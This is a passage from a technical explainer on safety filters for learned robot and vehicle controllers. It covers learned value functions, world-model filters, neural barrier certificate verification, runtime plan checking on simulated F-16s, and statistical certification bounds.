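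The network accepted only 0.14% of the starting states that led to failure. But so few states are safe in this task that these errors make up between 3% and 4% of the states it accepted. The error rate can therefore be low over the whole state space but much higher in the set where the policy will operate.

The largest tests had 40 and 80 variables, and the network accepted about 2% of the states it should have rejected. These systems split into simple parts, so the researchers knew the exact answer. The tests are weaker evidence about a robot whose 80 variables all affect one another.

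### Safety from images

Feng and colleagues also trained a wrapper for simulated racing cars. Its inputs are an overhead image of 128 by 128 pixels and the car's speed and steering. With the wrapper, a deliberately poorly tuned policy had no collisions in 50 trials on familiar and new tracks, at average speeds above 9 m/s. That result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. Without the wrapper, the policy crashed in 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. A small real car then drove ten laps without a collision.

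These images are easier to process than camera pictures because each pixel already records whether a place is free or blocked. Wrappers that use a real camera usually rely on a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action. *AnySafe* (2025) trains the value function and the fallback controller entirely inside this model. The user can specify a new danger by supplying an image of it.

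*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies such a wrapper to a real robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Learned safety models are most useful for constraints like this. The unfiltered policy spilled sweets every time. The wrapper could compare thousands of possible actions in about 10 milliseconds. It filtered effectively only after training on data from both the task policy and the fallback controller.

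The compression can remove information the wrapper needs. If a sealed bag and an open one produce the same list of numbers, the wrapper has to treat them alike, so it either blocks harmless movements of the sealed bag or allows spills from the open one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this causes.

The model's predictions can also be wrong, and the errors carry over into the value function. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with what the camera shows next. When the predictions have been poor, the wrapper considers a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them.

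### When the safety model is wrong

A learned *V* can make the wrapper overcautious in states where it is too low, and can let the wrapper accept an action that makes a crash unavoidable where it is too high. Suppose the car is 4 units from the wall with a speed of 3. The true value is −0.5, but if the network's estimate is 0.5 too high, the wrapper treats the state as barely safe. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at a speed of 1.

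Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that rare arrangements of obstacles can produce such errors without any sign of trouble. The policy can make these errors more likely to cause collisions. In the three-car test, the learned fallback controller alone caused no collisions from the starts the network had accepted. The collision rates of 0.8% to 2.2% occurred when a goal-seeking policy was driving behind the wrapper. That policy keeps heading towards the edge of the safe set, where a small error is enough to change the sign of *V*.

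One remedy is to measure the errors and subtract a margin from the whole function. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues set the margin from three million simulated runs. Subtracting it removed the remaining collisions, but the wrapper then rejected more safe states. *ConDR* (2026) points out that the worst error determines how much of the safe set this correction removes. In the car example, a correction of 0.5 keeps the car half a unit farther from the wall everywhere, even where the network was exact.

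A better approach is to train the network so that it errs only on the cautious side. It doesn't have to match *V*. Suppose a function *W* satisfies, in every state,

*W*(*s*) ≤ min{*h*(*s*), max over all actions of *W*(next state)}

If *W*(*s*) is at least zero, the margin *h*(*s*) is too, so the state is safe. Some action also leads to a state where *W* is at least as high. The same argument applies there, so a controller can keep the system safe forever by always choosing such an action.

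Jang and Xiao search for violations of a condition of this kind during training while trying to make the accepted set as large as possible. They also cap the safety margin, so that obstacles beyond a known distance can't affect *W*. The network then needs only the robot's immediate surroundings as input, and it can adapt to a new scene of any size within milliseconds. But a search for violations can miss some, so the guarantee still depends on checking the inequality in every state.

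### Proving a neural safety function

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a neural controller and a neural barrier certificate together. At sampled states, they penalized every violation of the certificate's conditions until none was left. The conditions could still fail between the samples, so a solver checked them over the whole region. In their main example, a car with two state variables, the controller had only 5 hidden neurons and the certificate had 10.

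Newer verifiers can handle larger networks because they replace the exact calculation with simple bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such verifier. It finds a linear function that is below the network's output everywhere in a box of states. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate. If that minimum is positive, the network's output is positive at every state in the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again.

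For example, suppose we want to prove that max(0, *x*) − 0.5*x* + 0.1 is positive for every *x* between −1 and 1. The first term is never negative, so −0.5*x* + 0.1 is a valid lower bound. But this bound is −0.4 at *x* = 1, so it doesn't prove that the function is positive. If we split the interval at zero, the function equals −0.5*x* + 0.1 on the left half and 0.5*x* + 0.1 on the right. Neither expression falls below 0.1 on its half, so the function is positive on the whole interval. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of such regions at once.

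In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extended these bounds to the slope of a network. They needed the slope to prove that some available action keeps the system inside the safe set. A wrapper can use any such action as its fallback, and the proof covers every policy behind the wrapper.

They verified all six of their test functions. Most had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the largest had three layers of 128, 256 and 128. The proofs took between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. An older solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two functions that the new method verified in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. The older solver ran out of time on two others.

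So simple controllers are no longer the only ones that can be proved safe, at least for small systems. The number of state variables is now a greater obstacle than the size of the network. The 36-minute proof, probably for a cart-pole with four variables, required checking three million regions. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and ten trillion for the quadrotor's thirteen. A verifier can leave the boxes large where the answer is clear, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which uses the same splitting method to prove stability, acknowledges that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues had already verified linear controllers on systems with up to 18 variables.

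Training can make the proof easier. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains the certificate on whole regions instead of single states. It calculates the worst output the certificate could have anywhere in a region and penalizes that output if it violates a condition. Because the calculation covers every state, a total penalty of zero proves that the certificate meets its conditions, without a separate verification step.

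Some large systems don't need so many boxes because they are *monotone*, meaning that a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one. In a row of connected water tanks, for example, more water in any tank now never means less water later. If the tanks can't overflow from one state, they can't overflow from any lower state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property to reduce the proof to a limited number of checks along the boundary. Most robots aren't monotone, because pushing one joint further in one direction can swing another joint back.

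### Checking the plan instead of the controller

A wrapper can also use a fallback controller that nobody has proved safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each of the controller's plans while the machine is running:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with this action.
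3. A checker simulates the sequence. If the run is safe and repeating the last command would stay safe forever, the checker stores the sequence in place of the old one.
4. The machine executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the checker keeps the rest.

The system needs one safe sequence to start with. After that, the stored sequence is always safe, because the checker replaces it only with another safe one. If the fallback controller crashes, responds too late or proposes a sequence that would cause a collision, the machine follows the rest of the stored sequence. If the model and the checker are correct, a bad fallback controller makes the wrapper interfere more but can't make it unsafe.

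The researchers tested this on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre. The fallback controller used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. The original system was designed for two aircraft, and with three it let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With the checker, which required 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The checker allowed a separation of 1,600 feet, so the aircraft could stay closer to their direct routes.

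In the largest test, the checker kept fifteen aircraft, with 240 state variables in total, at least 1,500.5 feet apart; without it, two of them collided. No grid or box-splitting method could cover a general nonlinear system of that size. The checker can handle it because it simulates one path at a time and doesn't need a proof for all possible states.

The end of each plan must still be simple, because the checker has to verify with an easy argument that the final command is safe forever. For example, aircraft that fly straight and level while moving apart won't meet later. The check can therefore be simple even if a complex controller made the plan.

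However, the simulation has to finish in time. The F-16 program ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If it simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, a minute of flight would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. Faster code and more processor cores would help. The stored plan covers any delay, but the policy would be in control less often.

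The F-16 tests also assumed an exact model. With disturbances, the checker has to enclose all possible paths. The stored commands don't correct for errors along the way, so the enclosure can grow. Mehmood and colleagues computed the enclosure in about 2 milliseconds for seven simple robots with linear dynamics and 28 variables in total. They say the calculation is intractable for large nonlinear systems.

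A run-time check can also reduce the risk from a learned value function, because the function then only has to produce a good candidate recovery. The simulating filter that Oh and colleagues tested used its neural fallback controller this way.

### What capacity costs in test data

If a designer cannot prove that a wrapper is safe, they can still certify it statistically by testing it in randomly drawn situations. If the design is fixed before testing and fails in more than a share ε of situations, the chance that it passes *N* independent tests is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 1% and *N* = 1,375, that chance is less than one in a million. The number of tests needed does not depend on how many parameters the controller has.

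The designer needs more samples when the same ones also determine the design, because it may fit them and fail elsewhere. For convex design problems, a method called the *scenario approach* gives a sufficient number:

*N* ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*)

Here *d* is the number of adjustable parameters, and β is the accepted chance that the design fails at a rate above ε despite satisfying every sample. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, a design with 5 parameters needs about 3,800 samples, and one with 5,000 needs about a million.

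In a convex problem with *d* parameters, at most *d* of the samples determine the solution. Removing the others wouldn't change the design, so they work like fresh tests. With more parameters, more samples can shape the design, so the designer has to draw more samples in total to compensate.

Even a linear controller can take many samples to certify, because the number needed may depend on the certificate's parameters rather than the controller's. If Zhu and colleagues had fitted their degree-four certificates to sampled states instead of proving them algebraically, they would have needed about 5,800 samples for the pendulum's 15 coefficients and 970,000 for the eight cars' 4,845. The result would show only that the conditions hold in most states.

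The scenario bound doesn't cover neural network training because training is not a convex problem. A trained network may depend on any number of its samples, so using its number of weights as *d* gives no guarantee. The usual solution is to test the network on new samples after training, as Feng and colleagues did with the quadrotor. Their guarantee of at most 1% failures applies to starting states drawn uniformly from the certified set, with the learned controller flying. A new policy could bring the quadrotor to the failing states much more often, so engineers would have to test the wrapper again with that policy.
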